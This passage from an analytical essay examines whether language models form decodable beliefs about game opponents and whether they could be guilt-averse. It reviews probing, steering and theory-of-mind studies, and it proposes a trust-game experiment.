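They also trained a linear probe on the raw facts in the prompt. This probe predicted the opponent's action probabilities almost as well as the probe on the network's activity, but it did no better than chance at predicting the Nash equilibrium. The network had therefore transformed the payoffs into a form from which a linear probe could predict the equilibrium. A probe on an untrained network would also have been a useful comparison because, as Garg notes, even networks with random weights can support accurate probes.

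The comparison with stated beliefs is also somewhat uneven. The researchers drew each opponent's probability of playing A evenly from 0 to 1, so after a single A, the best estimate of that probability is 2/3, not 1. The prompt didn't include this distribution, but the probe could learn it from 2,600 training games. Part of the decoded beliefs' advantage may therefore have come from the probe's training.

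In another test, the prompt specified that the opponent was one of two types. In the easiest version, it gave each type's probability of playing A. In the second, these probabilities also depended on whether the round was red or blue. In the hardest, the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, so the model had to work out the equilibrium for each type before it could tell which one it was facing. Probes on the larger models identified the type more than 75 per cent of the time in the easiest version and less than 65 per cent in the second. In the hardest version, they were sometimes near chance.

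Yet when the researchers tested the models with all the payoffs in the prompt, Llama chose the best response in 94 per cent of the hardest games, more often than in the easier ones. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may choose their moves directly from the opponent's past moves, without representing the opponent's type. If so, the models didn't need the belief that the probe was meant to detect.

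### Beliefs that stop changing

A player's belief should also respond correctly to new evidence. In one of the prompts, the first type plays A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63. By Bayes' rule, each A should multiply the odds of the first type by 0.28 / 0.63 = 0.44, and each B should multiply them by 0.72 / 0.37 = 1.95, whatever the odds were before. Sobotka and colleagues correlated the logarithms of these factors with the changes in the decoded log odds, and they call this correlation the Bayesian coherence coefficient.

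In the early rounds, Llama's decoded belief changed by about the right amount. Later it changed too little, and the models' coefficients fell to less than half of their initial value by round 10. In poker and The Chameleon, they fell that far by the third turn. Stated beliefs were less coherent than decoded ones at the start, and they also became less coherent over time.

The result for the A/B games is the easiest to interpret, because the prompt gives the probabilities needed for Bayes' rule. In the other two games, the right update depends on how likely another model was to make its bet or give its clue in each possible situation. The researchers could calculate this, but a player can only guess. A model with a reasonable but different estimate of how its opponents bet would look incoherent.

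### From belief to action

Sobotka and colleagues tested whether the decoded beliefs affect play by steering the models. They added a multiple of the probe's weights to the model's activity so that the probe would decode a different belief, then checked whether the model's play moved closer to how it played when the facts really were different. In the A/B games, it did so in about 70 per cent of trials, against 50 per cent expected by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the figure was about 50 per cent. Steering towards a different secret word in The Chameleon also did no better than chance.

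The best direction for reading a belief may be a poor one for changing it, so a weak effect doesn't necessarily mean that the model makes little use of its belief. Suppose one number in the activity is the model's estimate plus the length of the history, and another is just the length. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. A real change in the estimate would alter only the first number. Adding the probe's weights to the activity also lowers the second, so later layers receive the wrong length.

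Sobotka and colleagues therefore also made a comparison that requires no steering. They calculated what each model would have earned in the A/B games if it had best-responded to its decoded belief. Doing so would have raised its expected payoff in about 95 per cent of games. Llama's own play got only 34 per cent of the way from random play to the best possible play, and best-responding to its decoded belief would have closed 96 per cent of the remaining gap.

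The 95 per cent figure is less striking than it sounds because it counts every game in which the model gave some probability to the worse action, however small the loss. The researchers also drew the payoffs at random, and in half of all such games one action is better whatever the opponent does. In the example they print, B yields 9.6 or 7.9 and A yields 4.2 or 4.4. A model that plays A there has made a mistake, but the mistake isn't a failure to use a belief about its opponent.

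One cause of such mistakes was a bias toward the letter A. When A was the best response to the decoded belief, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when B was the best response, B's probability was much lower and varied widely. The bias followed the letter even when the order of the two options was swapped. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced the bias and changed the models' play considerably, but did not consistently raise their payoffs.

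This problem is less common in newer models. Sobotka and colleagues couldn't record the internal activity of GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, so they used the beliefs it stated. Best-responding to those beliefs would have raised its payoff in only 8.5 per cent of games with two actions and 28.1 per cent of games with three.

### Is unused information a belief?

Sobotka and colleagues define an internal belief as the most accurate estimate of a hidden fact that a linear probe can read from the model when it chooses its action. They don't assume the model uses the estimate, so by their definition a model can believe that its opponent usually plays A and ignore that belief entirely. Such an estimate would fail Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition.

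Sobotka and colleagues have a good reply to the objection that the model may be unable to use the information. Each part of a later layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activity, as a linear probe does, so the next layer could read whatever the probe can. They also find that the information persists into the later layers, close to where the model selects its action. In Llama, probes for the opponent's type improve suddenly around layer 30, and probes for the model's next action improve in layers 35 to 40. They say that if the action conflicts with the information, the model has failed to turn belief into action, whatever the reason.

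But the payoff comparison shows only that the models fail to use information, which need not be a belief. The comparison uses the opponent's action probabilities, which a linear probe could predict almost as well from the raw prompt. Best-responding to the prediction from the prompt would also have raised the models' payoffs in most games. Showing that the models fail to use a belief would require evidence that they had formed an estimate of the probabilities, and had not merely kept the record from which a probe could form one.

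The definition also makes false beliefs hard to find. Suppose a model expects its partner to share with probability 0.9 when the true probability is 0.6, and the model's activity still contains a record of the partner's past choices. A probe trained on the true probabilities will learn to use that record and output 0.6. In game theory, the model's belief is 0.9, because that is the probability it acts on. A probe trained to predict the model's own answers would be more likely to find the 0.9. Sobotka and colleagues also trained probes of this kind, and found the model's stated beliefs easier to decode than the truth.

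Friedman and Duede add that a mind that had a whole representation of truth but never used it would be very unlike ours. They take this as a reason to doubt that an unused representation is a belief, even if it is accurate.

The requirement of use seems to me the better one here, because we want to know what the model's move depends on. By that standard, the 70 per cent from steering in the A/B games is the most relevant result in the study. It supports the conclusion that the decoded estimate, or something close to it, has some influence on what these models do. The evidence from the other two games is too weak to support even that conclusion.

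### Posteriors in trained networks

Another line of research asks whether training leads a network to compute the probabilities that Bayes' rule prescribes. As Garg notes, Mikulik and colleagues showed in 2020 that agents trained on many related tasks come to approximate Bayes-optimal inference within each task. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, 2025) reports that such agents often play almost optimally without a tidy representation of the posterior, the probabilities that remain after taking the evidence into account. Adding a component that learned to predict the agent's next observations brought the internal states closer to the posterior, even when agents with and without it both played optimally. Two agents with the same policy can therefore differ in their internal representations, which are what the mental reading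 of belief is about.

The clearest examples involve hidden states. Suppose a partner is in either a good or a bad mood. He shares with probability 0.9 in a good mood and 0.2 in a bad one, and after each round he keeps his mood with probability 0.8. A player who thinks both moods equally likely and sees him share should raise the probability of a good mood to 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82. Because his mood may change, the probability that it is good in the next round is 0.69, so the player should expect him to share with probability 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.2 = 0.68. If he had grabbed instead, the player should expect him to share with probability 0.39.

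Shai and colleagues showed in 2024 that small transformers, the type of network used in language models, represent such posteriors when trained on sequences from a process with hidden states. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, extended this to six ordinary language models that had not been trained for the purpose. They gave each model 20,000-letter sequences from 40 processes, 30 of which they had invented. The models' predictions improved over roughly the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the posterior over the hidden states, explaining 83 to 99 per cent of its variation at the best layer, while probes trained on shuffled or random posteriors failed.

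In the example with two moods, a probe can't tell whether a network represents the partner's mood or only his next move, because each determines the other. If he also has a third mood, in which he is as likely to share as in a good mood but will certainly be in a bad mood next round, two players can agree about his next move but disagree about the one after. Balcells and colleagues used some processes with this feature. In two of their four families, the networks' activity contained more information about the hidden state than the correct probabilities of the next letter could account for.

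Balcells and colleagues also changed the posterior inside the networks. They learned which activity went with each posterior, which avoids the problem with using a probe's weights, and then installed a different posterior over the last ten letters. In the final third of the layers, this moved the model's predictions close to those implied by the new posterior, while installing an unrelated posterior did not. In earlier layers, the network often undid the change and restored the original forecast. They acknowledge that the effect on predictions could come entirely from the part of the posterior about the next letter.

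Even here, Qwen3.5-9B did not use all the information in its internal activity. That information was enough for better predictions, but the model typically predicted about as well as a method that looks only at the last three to five letters.

These posteriors have much in common with a player's belief. They are probabilities for something hidden, they depend on the evidence in roughly the way Bayes' rule requires, and changing them changes what the network predicts. But the network only has to predict, so the experiment doesn't show how it would use the posterior to choose between actions with different payoffs. The process also doesn't react to the network's predictions the way an opponent might. The hidden states of the process don't represent anyone's beliefs, so a posterior over them isn't a second-order belief.

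Language models can represent somebody's belief, at least when the text states it. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, told models that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red. Capable models answer "blue" about Anna and "red" about the world. They seem to store both colours in the same format and use a separate mechanism to select the one the question is about. When Steele and colleagues transferred the stored value from one case to the other, the answer moved 87 to 95 per cent of the way. A probe for what the truster expects might therefore be reading what the trustee expects, unless the experimenter makes the two differ.

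### What a convincing intervention would look like

Suppose a probe finds an estimate of 0.6 in a model that plays the truster, and we can set this estimate to other values without changing the prompt. If it is the model's belief that the partner will share, and the model wants money, it should behave like this:

| Decision | Estimate set to 0.3 | Set to 0.6 | Set to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, when staying out pays 5 | stays out | trusts | trusts |
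| Trust, when staying out pays 7 | stays out | stays out | trusts |
| Bet at even odds that he will grab | bets | declines | declines |
| Trust, when trusting pays 10 whatever he does and staying out pays 5 | trusts | trusts | trusts |
| Paid forecast of sharing | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

A direction that only made the model choose "trust" more often could produce the first row, but we would have no reason to expect its effect to stop at the right point in the second row or to turn the model against the bet in the third. In the fourth row the partner's choice doesn't matter, so if steering makes the model stay out, it has changed something other than a belief about the partner. Risk aversion would change the exact thresholds, but if the model's choices favor more money, raising the estimate should never make it less willing to trust or more willing to bet on grabbing.

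The experimenter should find the direction in one of these tasks and test it in the others, with different names for the actions so that a bias toward one letter can't produce the result. A random change of the same size should not have the same effects. Since networks can repair a change in an early layer, the experimenter should also check that the new estimate persists in later layers. Otherwise a failure might only mean that the network had recomputed 0.6 from the partner's record.

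Sobotka and colleagues' steering experiment varied the payoffs from game to game, so their data could probably support a sharper test that separates games in which the best action depends on the opponent from games in which it doesn't. If steering works through a belief, it should change a points-seeking model's choices in the first group but not in the second.

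## Has a trained agent been shown to care what others believe?

A model that passed the tests just described would have a first-order belief about what its partner will do. An agent that cares what its partner believes, as the guilt-averse trustee does, must also estimate what the partner expects and value the same material outcome differently when that estimate changes. Researchers have studied the estimate far more than the valuation, but an agent can track others' beliefs without caring about them, as the trustee who wants only money does.

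### The false-belief test

Psychologists often use stories about a mistaken character to test whether children track other people's beliefs. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced this false-belief test in 1983. In one version, Sam finds a closed bag that is labelled "chocolate" but contains popcorn. A child who says that Sam expects chocolate has distinguished Sam's belief from the truth, which children learn to do between about ages four and six.

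*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how researchers began using the test on language models. Michal Kosinski had an assistant who didn't know his hypothesis write forty new stories, so that models couldn't have memorised them. GPT-4 did about as well on them as six-year-olds. Tomer Ullman made small changes to such stories, such as making the bag transparent so that Sam can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed many of the original stories but failed the altered ones.

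This debate is now mostly outdated. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) found that models trained to reason at length handle altered stories and prompts much better. They attribute the improvement to the models finding the right answer more reliably, and doubt that the models have a new way of reasoning about minds.

Even a perfect score would not answer an older objection, which Povinelli and Vonk (2003) raised in *Chimpanzee minds* about animals. In one experiment, a low-ranking chimpanzee was more willing to go for hidden food if a dominant rival hadn't seen where it was. The chimpanzee may have understood that the rival didn't know where the food was, or it may only have learned that rivals go after food if they were present and facing it when somebody hid it. Working out what the rival knows requires the same facts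 about where it was and which way it faced, and those facts are enough to predict what it will do. Povinelli and Vonk conclude that adding controls to such experiments will never show which explanation is right, because each control gives the animal another pattern of behaviour to go by.

They propose a different kind of test. A chimpanzee puts a red bucket over her head and finds that everything goes dark, then puts on a blue one that she can see through. She then sees two people wearing the buckets for the first time, and the experimenters record which of them she begs from. The colours must be arbitrary, and she must never have seen anyone else wearing a bucket, so that she can't rely on patterns she has observed in other people's behaviour.

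Kano, Krupenye and colleagues ran a version of this test in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*. Some apes first learned that a barrier was opaque and others that it was see-through, although the two looked identical from a distance. They then watched a video in which a man hid behind such a barrier while somebody moved an object and took it away. Apes that had learned the barrier was opaque looked longer at the place where the man had last seen the object, as if they expected him to search there. The other apes showed no such preference. The evidence is fairly thin, since the main comparison covered 30 apes and the two groups did not differ in where they looked first.

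Andrews, in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, plausibly argues that Povinelli and Vonk's own test is open to their criticism. An ape might have learned that nobody behind the barrier reacts to what happens in front of it, a rule that doesn't involve seeing or believing.

The objection is stronger for language models, because they were trained on many stories about people with mistaken beliefs. A model could answer "chocolate" because characters who haven't looked inside usually go by the label, and a slightly longer rule would handle transparent bags. An equivalent of the bucket test would need a cue that no text has explained. For example, an experimenter could scramble messages marked with an invented symbol before they reach the model, then test whether the model predicts that its partner will understand a message with that symbol.

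Still, the objection weakens as the range of situations grows. Povinelli and Vonk accept that mental states could be the simpler explanation for some imaginable set of data. If a single estimate of the partner's belief accounts for an agent's predictions across many kinds of evidence, a separate rule for each kind is no longer the simpler explanation.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

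The stories also leave out the agent's own choices. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish literal theory of mind (predicting what others will do) from functional theory of mind (adapting to them). A model that predicts its opponent will play rock again, but doesn't play paper, has only literal theory of mind. Riemer and colleagues found that many open models predicted well but adapted poorly, even to very simple partners. An agent can also adapt without predicting, like the learner that kept running scores for its own actions.

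In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested how 2,099 model agents and 251 people adapted in two games. In the inspection game, an employee works or shirks while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employee does best to work when the employer inspects and to shirk otherwise. The people and the models played 150 rounds as the employee. The program playing the employer tracked how often they worked and accounted for how its own moves would change their expectations.

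The researchers fitted several rules to each group's choices, including reinforcement learning and fictitious play. Another rule, "influence play", adds to fictitious play an estimate of how the employee's own choices will change what the employer does next, which Sohail and colleagues treat as a second-order belief. They also prompted some models to predict the employer's move before choosing. For most groups, the table compares how often the players worked with how often the best-fitting rule worked in simulations:

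| Player | Best-fitting rule | Worked: observed / simulated | Average payoff, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | influence play | 34% / 35% | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | influence play | 34% / 32% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4.1 | reinforcement | 5% / 59% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | influence play | 47% / 44% | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek | reinforcement | 1% / 66% | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | fictitious play | 40% / 34% | 0.50 |
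| Gemini 2.0 Flash, predicting first | influence play | 23% / 26% | 0.45 |

GPT-5 and people did not differ significantly in what they earned. The two reinforcement rows show that the best-fitting rule can still describe an agent poorly. DeepSeek shirked in almost every round, but the rule that fit it best would have chosen to work in two rounds out of three.

Predicting first raised the payoffs of all three models that tried it, but not always because the predictions were good. DeepSeek's were no better than chance, and Gemini's were worse. A model that nearly always shirks could gain just by varying its moves, because the employer responds to how often the employee works. The prompt also tells the model to forecast and then respond, so rules that include forecasts fit better afterwards, as expected.

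In the other game, rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 and people played 40 rounds against each of three programs, which reasoned at depths 0, 1 and 2. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three. Its scores rose with the opponent's depth, while people's fell slightly. Sohail and colleagues then used a model to infer from players' moves how deeply they thought their opponent reasoned. GPT-5 agents mostly played one level above their opponent, whatever its level. People did this clearly only against the depth-0 program.

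The comparison is not quite even because the models saw a list of the last ten rounds, whereas people had to remember them and choose within three seconds. Each GPT-5 agent also met only one opponent, and the researchers joined three agents' games to make one "participant". The agents adjusted to the opponent they had, but none had to notice that it was facing a new one. The analysis of depth excluded nearly half of the rounds because the inferred belief didn't favour any level strongly enough. Among the remaining players, those who matched their opponent's level more often did not score significantly higher.

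### What a fitted depth shows

A fitted depth of reasoning summarises a player's choices, so it is an as-if belief. Suppose a player has just played rock and her opponent plays paper because he assumes she will repeat it. She could choose scissors by working out his reasoning, or by following the rule "play the move that your last move beats". Two other rules are to repeat her last move and to play the move that beats it. An agent that kept a score for each of these three rules would soon find the best one against any opponent whose move depends in a fixed way on the agent's last move. It would seem to adjust its depth of reasoning without representing anything the opponent thinks. Sohail and colleagues' comparison doesn't exclude such an agent, because the reinforcement learners they fitted keep scores for the three moves, not for rules like these.

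The result does show that GPT-5 uses its opponent's past moves in a way that simple payoff maximization can't easily explain, which Riemer and colleagues found missing in earlier models. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say what happens inside GPT-5, because researchers can't access its internals. They cite two studies of open models. One found patterns of activity that correspond to a model's ability to represent another person's perspective, with more of them in larger models. The other traced social reasoning to a very small set of weights. Steele and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because transferring Anna's stored belief from one case to another changed the model's answers. But the text had stated that belief and the model only had to report it, whereas a trustee has to infer what the truster expects and then decide whether to give up money because of it.

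### Fitted preferences

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, come closer to the question of what a model values. They had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, play three games in both roles and asked what it expected the other player to do. Across six versions of a trust game, each with different payoffs, it trusted 97 per cent of the time and returned money 95 per cent of the time. In an earlier experiment with the same games, people trusted 44 per cent of the time and returned money 33 per cent of the time.

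They then fitted a utility function with a parameter called "guilt", which came to 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.24 for people. But this parameter measures how much a player dislikes ending up *ahead*, so it describes the inequality-averse trustee from earlier. If we ignore the other terms in their formula, a trustee with GPT-4o's estimate values grabbing 14 at 14 − 0.61 × 14 = 5.5 and shares, while one with the human estimate values it at 10.6 and grabs. Neither calculation uses what the truster expected. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, by Chen, Hansen and Lu, lists guilt aversion among the motives that evaluators could fit to a model's choices, but the guilt parameter it reports also measures dislike of being ahead.

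GPT-4o may not even be averse to inequality. It cooperated about equally often whatever the payoffs were, and Lu and colleagues suggest that it may simply follow a rule to cooperate when possible. It returned money 95 per cent of the time but expected only 64 per cent of others to do so. Lu and colleagues see this as an inconsistency between its actions and its beliefs, but a generous trustee can consistently expect others to be less generous. GPT-4o's decisions to trust fit its expectations well. In the version of the game where trusting was riskiest, a player could keep 30 by staying out, or trust and get 50 if the other player returned money and 10 if not. GPT-4o put the chance of a return at 0.6, which gives trusting an expected payoff of 34. In all six versions, its average stated belief made trusting the best choice for a player who wanted only points.

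The small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini, by contrast, almost never cooperated, except by accepting offers in the ultimatum game, and they expected little cooperation from others. Their choices can be explained without a social motive.

Other studies also find preferences about outcomes. Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) report that most models divide money equally, as if they disliked inequality more than people do, but that interventions such as removing the social context from the prompt change this. An equal split can't distinguish dislike of inequality from guilt aversion, because a guilt-averse player would also choose it if he thought the other person expected half. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, paired copies of Llama 3.3 70B with different attitudes to risk. The partners moved towards each other's choices, much as people do. People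 moved further when their partner had just moved towards them, but the models showed no detectable sign of this. The best-fitting formula included a weight on the partner's payoff, which was zero or negative for 42 per cent of the agents.

Inequality aversion is a serious alternative to guilt as an explanation of people's behaviour too. *Management Summary Research Study "Guilt and Fairness"* describes a trust game with 128 participants in which raising the truster's stakes should have opposite effects on cooperation under the two motives. The proportion of trustees who cooperated fell from 44 to 20 per cent, which supports inequality aversion.

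### Prompted mind-reading and apologies

In the ultimatum game, the other player can refuse the proposer's offer and leave both with nothing, so the proposer has a selfish reason to think about her. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, found that only five of ten models offered more in this game than in the dictator game, where the other player can't refuse. A forecast of what the other player would accept explains the difference for those five, without any concern for her expectations.

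Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, asked six models to reason about their own beliefs, desires and intentions, the other player's, or both, before bargaining over $10. They report that this brought the models' behaviour closer to human norms, but most of the effects of the reasoning method were no longer reliable once they accounted for dependence between the simulations. The "prosocial beliefs" in the title are the greedy, fair and selfless personalities assigned in the prompt. A model that asks for more after being told it is greedy is following a description of a preference about money, and it was also trained on plenty of text about how greedy people bargain.

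Apologies look more like guilt. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told models how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had supposedly ended, let them apologise, and then asked for their next move. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised almost every time they had defected and rarely otherwise. When only the model itself had defected, GPT-5.5 cooperated after 96 per cent of its apologies and Gemini 3.1 Pro after 99 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated in 73 per cent of such cases if it had apologised and 41 per cent if it hadn't. Mistral Large 3 often apologised for being exploited. In the version without earlier history, it did so in all 30 games, and all of them ended in mutual defection.

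These are only associations, since the models chose when to apologise. They also don't show that the models cared what the other player expected, because the experiment neither measured nor varied those expectations. People commonly apologise after doing harm, so a model that imitates human text would do the same. In a second experiment, models could also take over some of the other player's penalty. If a model has a penalty of 0 and the other player has 10, the model can make them equal by taking over 5, so inequality aversion could explain such compensation. To test for guilt, the researchers could have told the model that the other player had fully expected it to defect, which would give a guilt-averse agent less reason to compensate.

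Nobody seems to have published a direct test of guilt aversion in a language model, one that varies the partner's expectation while keeping the payoffs and messages the same. The stag-hunt agents trained with a guilt penalty don't provide such a test, because their networks had no input for what a partner expected.

### A decisive experiment

The trust game could provide such a test, with a language model as the trustee in many separate conversations, but the truster's payoff for staying out needs to drop from 5 to 1. A truster who wants money and can get 5 by staying out would not trust with a forecast of 0.2, so the model might doubt the forecast or suspect another motive. If she gets only 1 by staying out, trusting makes sense at any forecast above 0.1. The trustee would still get 5 if she stayed out, so trusting would be just as kind as before.

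The experimenter collects forecasts from trusters who chose to trust and shows the model one forecast, drawn at random, as Ellingsen and his co-authors did with people. The truster's message is always the same. In half of the conversations, the experimenter tells the model that the truster will see its choice. In the other half, the truster gets one total payment for twenty games with different trustees and never finds out what the model chose.

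In some conversations, the experimenter gives the forecast in unfamiliar words. The rules have the truster divide ten tokens between two boxes with invented names to show how likely she thinks each choice is. Nine tokens in one box mean a forecast of 0.9. The experimenter swaps the names in half of these conversations so that neither name alone can produce the result.

The predictions below use the earlier payoffs and formulas. The sensitivities are 1 for guilt, 0.125 for reciprocity and 3 for image concern, and the weight on disliking being ahead is 0.5. The verbal rule is to share when the text includes a statement, in ordinary words, that somebody expects sharing.

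| What the trustee learns | Guilt | Reciprocity | Image concern | Inequity aversion | Verbal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 0.2, she will see his choice | grabs | shares | shares | shares | grabs |
| Forecast 0.9, she will see his choice | shares | grabs | shares | shares | shares |
| Forecast 0.2, she won't see it | grabs | shares | grabs | shares | grabs |
| Forecast 0.9, she won't see it | shares | grabs | grabs | shares | shares |
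| Forecast 0.2 in unfamiliar words, she won't see it | grabs | shares | grabs | shares | grabs |
| Forecast 0.9 in unfamiliar words, she won't see it | shares | grabs | grabs | shares | grabs |
| Forecast 0.9, she won't see it, and she has already received a bonus of 14 | shares | grabs | grabs | grabs | shares |

With the bonus in the last row, grabbing leaves the two players equal, so a trustee who shared only to avoid being ahead no longer has a reason to share. The bonus doesn't change how far the truster's payoff would fall short of what she expected if the trustee grabbed. A trustee who wants only money grabs in every row.

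Real agents may have several of these motives, so the experimenter should compare how *often* the model shares in each row. This only works if the rate has room to change. A model that returns money 95 per cent of the time, as GPT-4o did, could be guilt-averse without showing it. The experimenter should first raise the payoff from grabbing until the model shares about half the time, then keep that payoff fixed. Given GPT-4o's fitted dislike of being ahead, the payoff would have to be more than about 26.

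A disclosed number may also influence the model simply because its inclusion in the prompt suggests that it is relevant. As a control, some conversations should include a forecast that the truster made about a *different* trustee. Guilt aversion gives the trustee no reason to respond to that number, so a response would suggest that the model tends to use any number in its prompt.

Forecasts between 0.2 and 0.9 allow a stricter test. With a sensitivity of 1, a guilt-averse trustee starts to share at a forecast of 0.4 when grabbing pays 14, and at 0.6 when it pays 16. Even a verbal rule that happened to cover the invented words would pass this test only if it reproduced this trade-off between money and disappointment.

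A model might pass all of this because it has learned from novels and advice columns how considerate people treat someone who is counting on them. Its concern would still be belief-dependent, since the model would have to work out what the other person expects and give up money accordingly. But the concern might belong to a character that the prompt suggests. The experimenter could check this by repeating the test with the model cast as a hard-nosed trader, as a program that manages a fund, and with no role at all.
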